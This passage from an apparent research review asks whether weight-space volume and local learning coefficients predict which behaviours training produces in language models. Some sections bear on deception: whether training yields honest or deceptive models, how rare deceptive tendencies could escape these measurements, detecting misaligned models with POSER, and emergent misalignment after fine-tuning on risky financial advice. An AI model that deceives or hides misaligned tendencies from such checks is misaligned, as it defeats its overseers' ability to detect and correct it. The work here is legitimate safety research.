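Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity by treating weight noise as an indirect way of changing the logits. At a noise level of 0.001, a linear approximation correctly predicted about 90% of the changes in the model's top choice of token, but this fell to 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where this explanation no longer works well. Dufour and colleagues also didn't measure how solution density changes with model size, and their language experiments stopped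 at seven billion weights. They show that the gains from selection and voting need no special explanation in terms of weight space, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out useful structure there.

### Behaviours that training finds and random search misses

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning seems to add. Gröger and colleagues studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its existing ones. The effect of these matrices normally varies with the input. When the researchers replaced this effect with its average over many inputs, the models kept about 85% of their improvement from fine-tuning.

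They then trained a "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector to the internal values at each layer, whatever the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, it reached 74.6% accuracy, against 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. A fixed vector can hardly store the answers to unfamiliar questions, so most of the ability must already be in the original model. But there are exceptions. In two models, LoRA learned to classify lists by their number of vowels somewhat better than chance, while the shift adapter stayed near chance.

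If fine-tuning only has to push a model into the right state, random noise should sometimes do so by accident. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 18 models, with 300 noisy copies per noise level. They retested the best 20 on new questions and counted a copy as an expert if it gained at least ten percentage points and still wrote fluently. On GSM8K, 12 of the models produced experts. On average, 20% of the retested copies were experts, but in ten of the models at most 3% were. Those ten include four of the 12 models with experts, and their few successes could be luck because each retest had only 64 questions.

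Success did not simply rise with size. The rate was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B but only 12% for Qwen3.6-27B, so the number of weights is a poor guide to success across different models. This doesn't refute Gan and Isola's trend within the Qwen2.5 family, because the search was much smaller than theirs and larger models may have less room to improve on an easy task.

The random search did much worse on nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate or applying a letter cipher. It found an expert in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and for six of the nine behaviours it found none in any model. Trained shift adapters got the cipher right 80% of the time and gave the correct entry from an arbitrary lookup table 86% of the time, though random search never found an expert for either task.

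These cases show that gradients reliably find behaviours whose density is too low to detect, which is a problem for any simple link between solution density and fine-tuning. They don't refute the weak version of the hypothesis, which compares two kinds of network that do equally well on the training data. A noisy copy that ignores the cipher does worse on that data than one that applies it, so the weak version doesn't cover this comparison.

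Gröger and colleagues also found that random search succeeded more often where the region around a trained shift was wide. In the widest quarter of regions, 17% of behaviours had an expert, while none in the narrowest quarter did. They measured the regions by changing the length and direction of the added vectors. This result may not support the volume explanation, because a wide region among those vectors need not correspond to a large volume of weights.

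### Do random search and fine-tuning find the same solution?

On GSM8K, Gröger and colleagues compared 328 random experts with trained shift adapters. The solutions overlap, but the typical expert changes the models' internal values mostly in different directions from the adapters. The experts' and adapters' changes had a median cosine similarity of 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two independently trained adapters, one using LoRA and the other a fixed shift, had a similarity of 0.64 by a related measure. Trained adapters solved 1.36 times as many of the experts' newly solved problems as chance would predict. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that experts and adapters arrive at the same state.

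The distances involved make a closer match unlikely. Among 5,000 random draws, the largest movement along any given direction is only about 3.7σ, or 0.018 when σ is 0.005. Chen and colleagues measured a movement of 3.1 when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers. The probability of a random draw moving that far along the same direction is about one in 10^86,000, so no feasible random search would do it. Random search can succeed only because very small movements along steep directions have visible effects, or because many different directions help.

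The same calculation limits what we can infer about the Bayesian posterior from solution density. A chance of one in 10^86,000 corresponds to about 197,000 nats. If the fine-tuning data contained two million tokens and the movement reduced the loss by 0.1 nats per token, the data would supply 200,000 nats of evidence, enough to outweigh that improbability. Typical noisy copies would then be as poor a guide to the posterior around θ₀ as untrained transformers are to competent ones, because the posterior could consist mainly of networks much like the fine-tuned one, which random draws would never include.

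Solution density is the share of noisy copies that pass a test, so it still measures volume. But the test is a benchmark score, so copies can pass just by formatting their answers better or getting lucky. Solution density may also indicate how easy it is to improve performance on a task. Gan and Isola suggest that high density helps explain why reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards sometimes works, since even a step in the wrong direction has a good chance of helping.

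To test the volume hypothesis, it would be more useful to measure the volumes of different kinds of model that pass the same test. One could take noisy copies that do equally well on the fine-tuning data and count how many are honest in situations the data don't cover. If 60% were honest, repeated fine-tuning runs might produce honest models about 60% of the time, every time, or never. In the two-weight example, gradient descent always produced the same kind of network, although random draws were almost evenly split. None of these studies sorted noisy copies this way or compared the proportions with the results of repeated fine-tuning.

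## How can volume be estimated in a language model, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Randomly drawn weights almost never produce a competent language model, so researchers start from a trained model and measure the region around it. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the region's size. A second method, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, estimates how fast the region shrinks as the loss cutoff falls. Researchers have applied the first method to a model with 31 million weights and the second to models with up to 6.9 billion. Both give plausible trends over a training run, but their absolute figures are unreliable. Neither method measures the volume of all the models that behave in a given way.

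### Measuring outward from a trained model

The local volume of a trained network is the probability that random starting weights would land in the neighbourhood where behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose estimate it in five steps:

1. Take the trained weights as the centre, and choose some text to test the model on. For Pythia 31M, this was 20 passages from the Pile, with 10,926 tokens in total.
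2. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
3. Move the weights in that direction until the model's predictions differ from the original ones by an average of 0.01 nats per token, measured by KL divergence. The distance moved is the radius in that direction.
4. Repeat this for many directions (1,000 for Pythia 31M).
5. Convert the radii into a volume.

For ordinary volume in N dimensions, the last step uses the formula

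volume = B × average of r^N

where r is the radius in a random direction and B is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions, this is π times the average squared radius. Because ordinary volume can be infinite, Scherlis and Belrose also weight each point along the way by its density under the initialisation distribution.

Huang, Emam and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), but they put the cutoff on the loss instead of on the change in predictions. Scherlis and Belrose measure that change with the KL divergence, which has the advantage of always being zero at the trained weights, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum of the loss.

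Both versions include only the points reachable from the centre in a straight line without crossing the cutoff. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes that this misses any part of a low-loss region that lies around a bend. But it argues that this local volume may be more useful than the volume of the whole region, because the whole region could be infinite and contain networks with very different test losses.

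### Why random directions miss most of the volume

Suppose a neighbourhood is an ellipsoid. Half the weights are sensitive and can move by only 1 before the predictions change too much, while the other half can move by 100. The ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of these distances, which is 10. But a random direction changes all the weights by similar amounts, so it leaves the neighbourhood once the sensitive weights move too far, at a radius of about 1.4. With 30 million weights, using 1.4 instead of 10 makes the estimated volume too small by a factor with more than 25 million digits.

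The formula is still correct as an average over every direction, but nearly all the volume comes from rare directions that hardly change the sensitive weights, and no feasible sample would include one. More samples barely help, because the estimate stays close to the largest value found so far. A large overestimate is very unlikely, since by Markov's inequality the probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^−m. In practice, the method therefore gives a lower bound on the local volume.

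Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by preconditioning, which means choosing directions that move insensitive weights further and then correcting for this choice. In the example, they would multiply the movement of the insensitive weights by 10 and that of the sensitive ones by 0.1. In the new coordinates the neighbourhood is a ball of radius 10, so any single direction gives the exact volume.

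Preconditioning a volume estimate for a real network requires knowing how sensitive the network is to each weight. Adam's running averages of squared gradients are a rough guide. On a network of 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits, these averages worked about as well as calculating the curvature for each weight directly. Surprisingly, the full matrix of curvatures, which includes interactions between weights, was hardly better than no preconditioning. Scherlis and Belrose suggest overfitting as a possible cause but don't have a full explanation.

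Adam's averages also treat each weight separately. If only the sum of two weights matters, a large increase in one has no effect when the other decreases by the same amount, but both weights look sensitive on their own. The adjusted estimate can therefore still be much too small. For Pythia 31M, it was only modestly larger than the unadjusted one.

### Checking the figure for Pythia 31M

The estimated probability for the trained Pythia 31M is one in 10^360,000,000, the figure converted earlier to nats per token. The local volume fell sharply at the start of training and then more smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, because a model that has learned more takes more information to specify. The decline is weak evidence for the volume hypothesis, since any successful optimizer has to move from typical random weights to much rarer ones.

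The absolute figure looks suspicious when converted into bits. Hugging Face's *Pythia-14M-deduped* page lists 4.74 million weights for the 31M model, excluding embeddings. The embeddings are two tables, each with 256 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens, and they bring the total to about 30.5 million weights. A probability with 360 million digits corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, but the model's official Hugging Face repository stores each weight in 16 bits.

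This isn't a strict contradiction, because the local volume also depends on how unusual the trained weights are under the initialisation distribution. Rounding to 16 bits leaves an interval around each weight about a thousandth of the weight's size. If a weight is one standard deviation from zero under the initialisation distribution, a random draw lands in its interval about once in 6,000 tries, which corresponds to 12 or 13 bits. The figure rises to 27 or 28 bits at five standard deviations and reaches 39 bits only at about 6.4. Networks can usually tolerate larger changes than this rounding, in which case the weights would have to be even further out to reach 39 bits.

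So either training made Pythia's weights very large compared with their starting spread, or the estimated volume is much too small, or both. Without knowing how much the weights grew, we can't tell how much each contributes. Large weights would also make the underestimate worse, because when a neighbourhood's centre is far out in the tail of the starting distribution, most of its probability is on the side nearest zero, and in high dimensions random directions hardly ever point that way.

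The choice of test text reveals a more definite error. The sample has 10,926 tokens, so it uses at most 10,926 of the 50,000 input vectors. The unused vectors, at least 39,000 of them, contain about 10 million weights, a third of the total. These weights have no effect on the measured predictions, so they should add nothing to the negative log volume. But each random direction changes them along with the other weights, and their movement ends when the others reach the cutoff. If they contributed the average of 39 bits each, they would account for 118 million of the 360 million digits. Preconditioning should reduce this error, but Adam's averages come from the training text, where many of these tokens do appear.

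This error may also explain why the estimated volume is roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power N/2, as if every weight mattered. With a third of the weights unused, the true exponent should be at least a third lower. But the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance along almost any random line, so halving the cutoff divides each radius by about √2. The volume formula then gives an exponent of about N/2 no matter how many weights are unused. Scherlis and Belrose suggest other explanations, such as their use of KL divergence instead of training loss.

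Counting exact copies of the network hardly changes the total. The configuration file on Hugging Face gives Pythia 31M six layers with 1,024 hidden units each. The units within a layer can be reordered in 1,024! ways, or about 10^2,640, without changing the function. Over six layers, this gives about 10^15,800 copies, all with the same local volume because the initialisation distribution treats the units alike. Reordering the attention heads and the 256 internal channels multiplies the number of copies by about 10^500. Together, the copies reduce the 360 million digits by only about 16,000. Networks that behave like Pythia 31M but have quite different weights could add far more volume, but nobody knows how to count them.

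### Networks trained to generalise badly

To compare good and bad solutions, researchers need networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. Ordinary training rarely produces these, so Huang and colleagues deliberately trained "poisoned" networks. They added a second set of examples, from the same source as the training set, and rewarded the network for getting those wrong:

loss = (1 − β) × ordinary loss on the training set + β × reversed loss on the poison set

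Here β is the share of poisoned examples in each batch. A large enough network can meet both objectives. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the ordinary network and 28.2% for the poisoned one. On a simpler task with data arranged in a spiral, poisoned training found bad solutions close to every recorded point on the path of ordinary SGD.

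Huang and colleagues then estimated volumes from 3,000 random directions, with a loss cutoff of 0.1. On the house-number images, good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of bad ones. If the network had about 270,000 weights, like the one they trained on CIFAR-10, a 9% larger radius would be enough to produce this ratio.

They also designed a task where the sensible solution, a circular boundary between two rings of points, should have little volume because the gap between the rings is narrow. Networks trained on it learned contorted boundaries instead. This result fits the volume hypothesis, but it also fits the idea that optimizers tend to find boundaries far from the training points, regardless of their volume.

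Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning test on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the unpoisoned one, with or without preconditioning. This difference appeared even when they measured volume by changes in predictions on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. The estimate could therefore detect a difference between the networks that their ordinary behaviour did not show.

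For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think poisoning at first only slowed learning. A larger volume can therefore mean a network has learned less, so a comparison is fair only if the networks have learned the training task equally well.

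The test compares the volume around individual solutions. There are 10^10,000 ways to assign ten labels to 10,000 new images, and almost all of them are bad. If each bad labeling had its own small region, those regions together could have as much volume as a good region 10^10,000 times the size of each one. The poisoned networks were also trained on a different objective. The test shows that bad solutions exist and have less volume around them, but not whether ordinary training avoids them for that reason.

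### The local learning coefficient

The other main method ignores the region's size and measures how fast it shrinks. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is less than c above its lowest value. According to singular learning theory, as c approaches zero,

V(c) ≈ C × c^λ × (log 1/c)^(m−1)

where C is a constant and m is a whole number, usually less important. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In a bowl that curves in all N directions, λ is N/2. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance contributes ¼ instead of ½, and a completely flat direction contributes nothing. If the loss is (u + v)², for example, only the sum of the two weights matters, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

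To estimate λ, researchers use Langevin dynamics, the combination of downhill steps and random kicks described earlier, to sample weights w near the trained weights w*. The sampler aims for a probability density proportional to

exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²]

and the estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × [average L(w) − L(w*)]

Here L is the average loss on n examples, β is the inverse temperature, and γ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back towards w*. The method works because, if this pull is weak, random noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ) for each curved direction. Multiplying the increase by nβ gives ½ per direction.

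Two networks with the same coefficient can have very different volumes, because the coefficient leaves out the constant C. For example, a bowl with a curvature of 1 in every direction and a bowl with a curvature of 100 in every direction both have a coefficient of N/2, but the first has 10^N times the volume of the second at every small cutoff.

### Results in models with billions of weights

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The coefficient rose smoothly during training in all but the smallest models. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

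Nobody knows the true coefficients of these models, so Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with how well the models could be compressed. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. A model in a smaller region should need finer rounding. Over much of each training run, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of 0.98). When they instead added random noise in proportion to each weight, models with higher estimated coefficients mostly tolerated less noise. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for every weight.

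The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities tend to rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate closely. Plotting the compression results against training steps gave similar curves. The fits also left out some checkpoints. The study supports using the coefficient to follow one model through training, but not to compare two models that have trained for equally long.

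Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, estimated coefficients for 144 separate components of Pythia-1B on the task of predicting closing brackets. Removing components with higher coefficients tended to change the predictions more (a rank correlation of 0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that applied related sampling methods to a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) with nine billion weights.

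### What the sampler settings do to the estimate

Urdshals and colleagues' estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights, and they list these unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. The results for local volume suggest a much larger exponent of N/2, which would be about 15 million for Pythia 31M.

The sampler's settings help explain the low values. In a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature h contributes

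½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. At these settings, a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes half of its full value of 0.5, and one with a curvature of 0.1 contributes only about 0.005. The estimate is therefore closer to a count of the steepest directions than to a count of all the directions that affect the loss, whereas volume also depends on the many shallow ones.

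Changing the sampler's settings doesn't lead to a stable answer. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the count of directions that matter was still growing at the highest sensitivity they tested. The count should level off if a model has a clear division between directions that matter and directions that don't, but they found a continuous range of curvatures. Urdshals and colleagues couldn't get stable estimates at the temperature that theory recommends.

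The sampler may also leave the region it is supposed to measure. With γ at 300, the spring alone allows each weight to vary with a standard deviation of about 0.058, nearly three times the 0.02 that Pythia 31M's configuration lists for its starting weights. Ji and colleagues found that, with standard settings, the sampler moved the weights of Pythia-1B by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the spring enough to prevent this, the samples mostly reflected the spring and contained little information about the model.

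The main measurements therefore covered only changes that preserved the predictions. For these changes, the loss was so close to quadratic that ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. Singular learning theory differs from simpler methods mainly in how it treats directions that are not quadratic, so it added little at this scale.

### Testing the estimator where the answer is known

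In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients can be calculated. These networks multiply their input by a series of matrices, with no activation functions in between. The best sampler was a version of Langevin dynamics that adjusts the step size for each weight, much like the one Urdshals and colleagues used. It gave useful estimates in networks with up to about 100 million weights.

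This success has no theoretical explanation so far. The usual proofs that such samplers converge assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly as the weights move away from a minimum. The gradient of a linear network with more than one layer does grow too quickly, and in some problems of this kind a basic Langevin sampler diverges at any step size. Good results on linear networks also don't guarantee good results on transformers, and exact coefficients are known for few other models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a method that always finds the coefficient, but only for models with two parameters.

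### Models that are not at a minimum

The coefficient is defined for weights at a minimum of the loss, but language model training stops while the loss is still falling. If better weights lie nearby, the sampler drifts towards them, and the average loss can fall below the starting loss. The estimate is then negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem, as Scherlis and Belrose do, by measuring the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions. The result then describes how many ways there are to behave like that model, including its mistakes, rather than to reach a low loss.

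Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give a reason why estimates based on the loss can still be useful. They break the statistics of text into patterns of varying strength and show that, under certain assumptions, weak patterns hardly affect the estimate. A model may be close to a minimum of the loss on a simplified version of the text that contains only the strong patterns. The temperature determines how much detail this version includes.

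This is reassuring for measurements of general language ability, but less so for safety. A tendency to deceive in rare situations might affect only weak patterns, or only patterns that don't occur in the test text, so two models could differ in this tendency and still have almost the same estimated coefficient.

### From one model to a kind of model

The weak version of the volume hypothesis depends on the total volume of each kind of network, such as honest or deceptive ones. The local volume of one model gives only a lower bound on the total for its kind, so comparing the local volumes of an honest model and a deceptive one doesn't show which total is larger.

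| Quantity | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Local volume | The probability that random weights land near one trained model | Other regions with the same kind of behaviour |
| Local learning coefficient | How fast the region around one model shrinks as the cutoff falls | The region's size, as well as all other regions |

Solution density also describes only the area around one model. None of these quantities gives the probability that training reaches a region, because that probability depends on the basin of attraction and the optimizer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the geometry in singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

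The estimates are also too imprecise to detect the differences that matter in arguments about deception. Hubinger's advantage of 10,000 bits is only about 3,000 digits, while the unused input vectors alone could have changed the figure for Pythia 31M by more than 100 million digits. Such errors might largely cancel when comparing two similar models on the same text, but they would have to cancel to within about one part in 40,000 to detect a difference that small.

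EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, has tried using local volume to detect misaligned language models. The test came from POSER, an earlier study that looked for such models by disturbing their internal activations. Changing the weights gave sharply different results from disturbing the activations, which surprised the researchers. The results still differed when they measured behaviour by KL divergence and changed only the weights in the layer that POSER had used.

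## Which experiments could test the volume hypothesis on the largest models?

To test the weak version of the volume hypothesis, researchers need to measure how often training produces each behaviour they compare and how much volume that behaviour has. Measuring the frequency requires many training runs, but developers usually pretrain each of their largest models only once. Researchers have repeated the pretraining of small models and the fine-tuning of larger ones, and found that runs with nearly the same score on a standard test can behave very differently elsewhere. They didn't measure the volumes of those behaviours. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers could try to measure both frequency and volume in a large model.

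### What a single run can show

If a developer trains one model and it turns out honest, the chance that training produces an honest model could still be as low as 5%, since one run in 20 would then give this result. A single run therefore can't show which of two behaviours training usually produces.

Repeating all of pretraining quickly becomes impractical because it takes so much compute. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) mentions a set of ten Llama-2-7B models, each trained on 210 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. On a graphics processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second, one such run would take about 6,100 hours. Running it 3,000 times would take about 18 million hours, and the largest models would need far more.

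Three substitutes need less compute: pretraining small models many times, repeating only the fine-tuning of a large model, and resetting part of a pretrained model and continuing to train it.

### Same test score, different behaviour

In the best-known experiment of this kind, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On test sentences from the same source as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of labels on average.

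They then used HANS, a test set on which shortcuts such as matching words give wrong answers. Some of its questions swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) moved the weights of the same models in a straight line from one model to another. Between two models that relied on word matching, or two that didn't, the loss rose little or not at all. Between models of different kinds, it often rose and fell again. Most runs had settled in a low-loss region where models used syntax, and the rest in a separate one where models treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A model's region predicted its behaviour much better than the flatness of its minimum did.

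This is close to the comparison the weak version requires. It has two kinds of network and a count of how often training finds each, but it doesn't include the networks' volumes. The two groups also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary test sentences, so they weren't exactly tied.

### Repeating pretraining

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times and fine-tuned each model five times per task. Each pretraining run took about 1,728 hours of computation on Google's specialised chips. They also introduced a statistical method that resamples both the models and the test examples, so that researchers don't mistake a lucky pretraining run for a general effect.

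Van der Wal and colleagues did the same for Pythia, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally similar across runs of the same size, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. But on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs was only about halfway between chance and perfect. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some abilities appear abruptly in these models when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs, and that the timing varies randomly.

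The largest set of repeated pretraining runs comes from Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles, using questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups. Pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

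Repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed most of this variation. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, results for the same pretrained model were usually similar, except for models near the boundary between good and bad. A thousand fine-tunings of one language model could therefore agree with each other but differ from fine-tunings of a model from another pretraining run.

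### Random variation in larger models

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 10% multiple-choice data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format in every run.

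Studies that repeat ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning usually have only a few runs:

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning five times. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-weight Llama model was anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the random seed moved a benchmark score about twice as much as the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points.
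- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on coding tasks three times. Scores had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points at 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 at seven billion.
- *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to play social games, and about six of eight runs learned strategies with higher rewards. In one game, the other two always defected.

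The last result also shows how a technical fault can distort the count. The failed runs had bad updates because the probabilities used for training drifted away from those the model had used to write its answers, so it would be a mistake to count these runs as evidence about volume.

### How many runs are enough?

If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, so if a behaviour appears in none of N runs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/N. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs. The table gives the exact limits for the studies above.

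| Study | What the researchers repeated | Runs | Highest plausible rate of an unseen behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Park | Pretraining of a small transformer | 278 | 1.1% |
| McCoy and colleagues | Fine-tuning of BERT | 100 | 3.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Training after a partial reset | 80 | 3.7% |
| Sellam and colleagues | Pretraining of BERT | 25 | 11% |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | Pretraining of Pythia, at each size | 10 | 26% |
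| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, in each setting | 3 | 63% |

Only three of Yang and Park's 278 models scored 40% or more on the mixed questions. If they had trained 50 models, they would have had about a 58% chance of seeing none that good.

Counting runs also limits which volume ratios we can check. If behaviour B never appears in 3,000 runs, we can conclude only that A is favoured by at least 1,000 to one, or 6.9 nats. Establishing a 10-nat difference would take about 66,000 runs, but volume estimates for language models can differ by thousands or millions of nats.

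Suppose volume favours behaviour A over behaviour B by 1,000 nats, and A appears in 99% of runs and B in the rest. Odds of 99 to one are only 4.6 nats, so the optimizer must have cancelled 995.4 nats of A's advantage. Volume correctly predicts which behaviour is more common but greatly overestimates the odds. For most pairs of behaviours, then, the practical test is whether the one with more volume is also more common. Guessing would be right half the time, so one pair is weak evidence. The probability of getting five independent pairs right by chance is about 3%.

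### Fine-tuning one large model thousands of times

The most direct test is to fine-tune a large model many times on data that leave some behaviour open, and compare how often each behaviour appears with its volume. The data might contain only questions on which honest and dishonest models give the same answers, for instance. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a single point, so it has no natural prior. A small adapter with random starting weights would provide one:

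1. Freeze the model and add an adapter with, say, 8,192 weights. Draw all of them from a narrow bell curve.
2. Train 3,000 such adapters to the same loss, each with new starting weights and a new order of examples.
3. Sort the results by how they behave on questions that the training data don't cover.
4. Sample adapters from the posterior, keep those with the same loss, and count how many show each behaviour.

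Step 4 requires only the ratio of the two behaviours' volumes, not the absolute volume of either. The sampler should start from many random adapters as well as trained ones, or it may miss regions that training never reaches.

The training would take little compute. With two million tokens per run, a seven-billion-weight model would need about 3.5 minutes on the processor described above, so 3,000 runs would take about 175 hours. The same runs would take about 25,000 hours for a model that used a trillion weights for each token. Sampling could take much more compute than training, as it did for the small image network that Izmailov and colleagues sampled. Estimating one local volume by the method in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* takes 50,000 passes over the data. With 10,000 tokens of text, this would take about five hours for the seven-billion-weight model, but the estimate would cover only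 the neighbourhood of one solution.

If, across several pairs, the behaviour with more volume were usually the more common outcome, that would support the weak version for fine-tuning. If training regularly favoured the behaviour with less volume, the weak version would be wrong in this setting. Neither result would settle what happens in pretraining, because all the runs would start from the same pretrained model.

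### Changing the optimizer at equal loss

A second experiment compares how often each behaviour appears under different optimizers, without estimating volumes. One can train with SGD, AdamW and Muon from the same set of random starting weights and stop each run at the same loss. Volume under a fixed prior doesn't depend on the optimizer, so if volume determines how often each behaviour appears, the frequencies should be similar. Weight decay should be off, because it acts like a different prior under each optimizer. Existing comparisons of optimizers measure abilities and flatness but don't count outcomes over many runs.

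An experiment would need about 390 runs with each optimizer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 60%. Three optimizers would take about 1,200 runs, or 70 hours for the seven-billion-weight model. If changing the optimizer changed which behaviour was more common, volume could not be deciding the outcome under all of them. Unchanged rates would be evidence for the volume hypothesis, but weaker evidence, because the optimizers might share a bias.

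The experiments should also vary the step size and batch size. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a simple two-valley model in which SGD can hop between valleys early in training before settling in one. Stronger noise delays the settling and makes the flatter valley more likely, even though the valleys' volumes stay fixed.

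Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did something similar with learning-rate schedules. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They looked for a schedule that gave clearly better-behaved models at the same or lower training loss, and found none. This suggests the bad outcome doesn't depend on one particular schedule. But all the schedules might have led to the same low-loss region, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the result doesn't show whether volume was responsible.

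### Repeating the comparison at different scales

A clear result for one model might not hold for a larger one. Researchers could repeat the comparison for several model sizes and amounts of data to see whether the density term grows faster than the volume term. The Pythia models are suitable because ten pretraining runs exist at each size. Fine-tuning all 50 models 100 times on two million tokens would take at most about 17 hours of processor time, so volume estimates would account for most of the computation.

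Singular learning theory predicts how the posterior odds between two solutions change with the amount of data. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the log n term in the formula that Carroll and colleagues tested dominates when the solutions have similar training loss. If their local learning coefficients differ by 1, each tenfold increase in data then multiplies the odds in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient by ten. If they differ by 5, it multiplies the odds by 100,000, and the less likely behaviour soon becomes too rare to count. The experiment therefore needs pairs of solutions with nearly equal coefficients. Odds that changed at the predicted rate would support the hypothesis, while odds that stayed flat or moved the other way would count against it.

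Existing results don't show a simple trend with size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of five Pythia runs at each size. After about 2,000 steps, the runs of the larger models slowly became more alike, while those of the smallest model didn't. On rare tokens, the runs ended further apart than they had started. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two BERT models 1,000 times each. The error rate varied more for the larger model, with a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points against 0.80 for the smaller.

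Extrapolating to the largest models would be reasonable if, as models grew, volume kept predicting the more common behaviour and the optimizer did not cancel a growing share of the advantage that larger volume gives. If that share rose steadily toward 100%, it would suggest that volume stops determining the outcome at some larger size.

### Measuring the starting region

If the order of the data is fixed, the probability that training produces a behaviour equals the share of possible sets of starting weights that lead to it. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating this share directly with the training Jacobian, a table of numbers that shows how a small change in each starting weight would change each final weight. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) calculated the Jacobian for a network of 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits.

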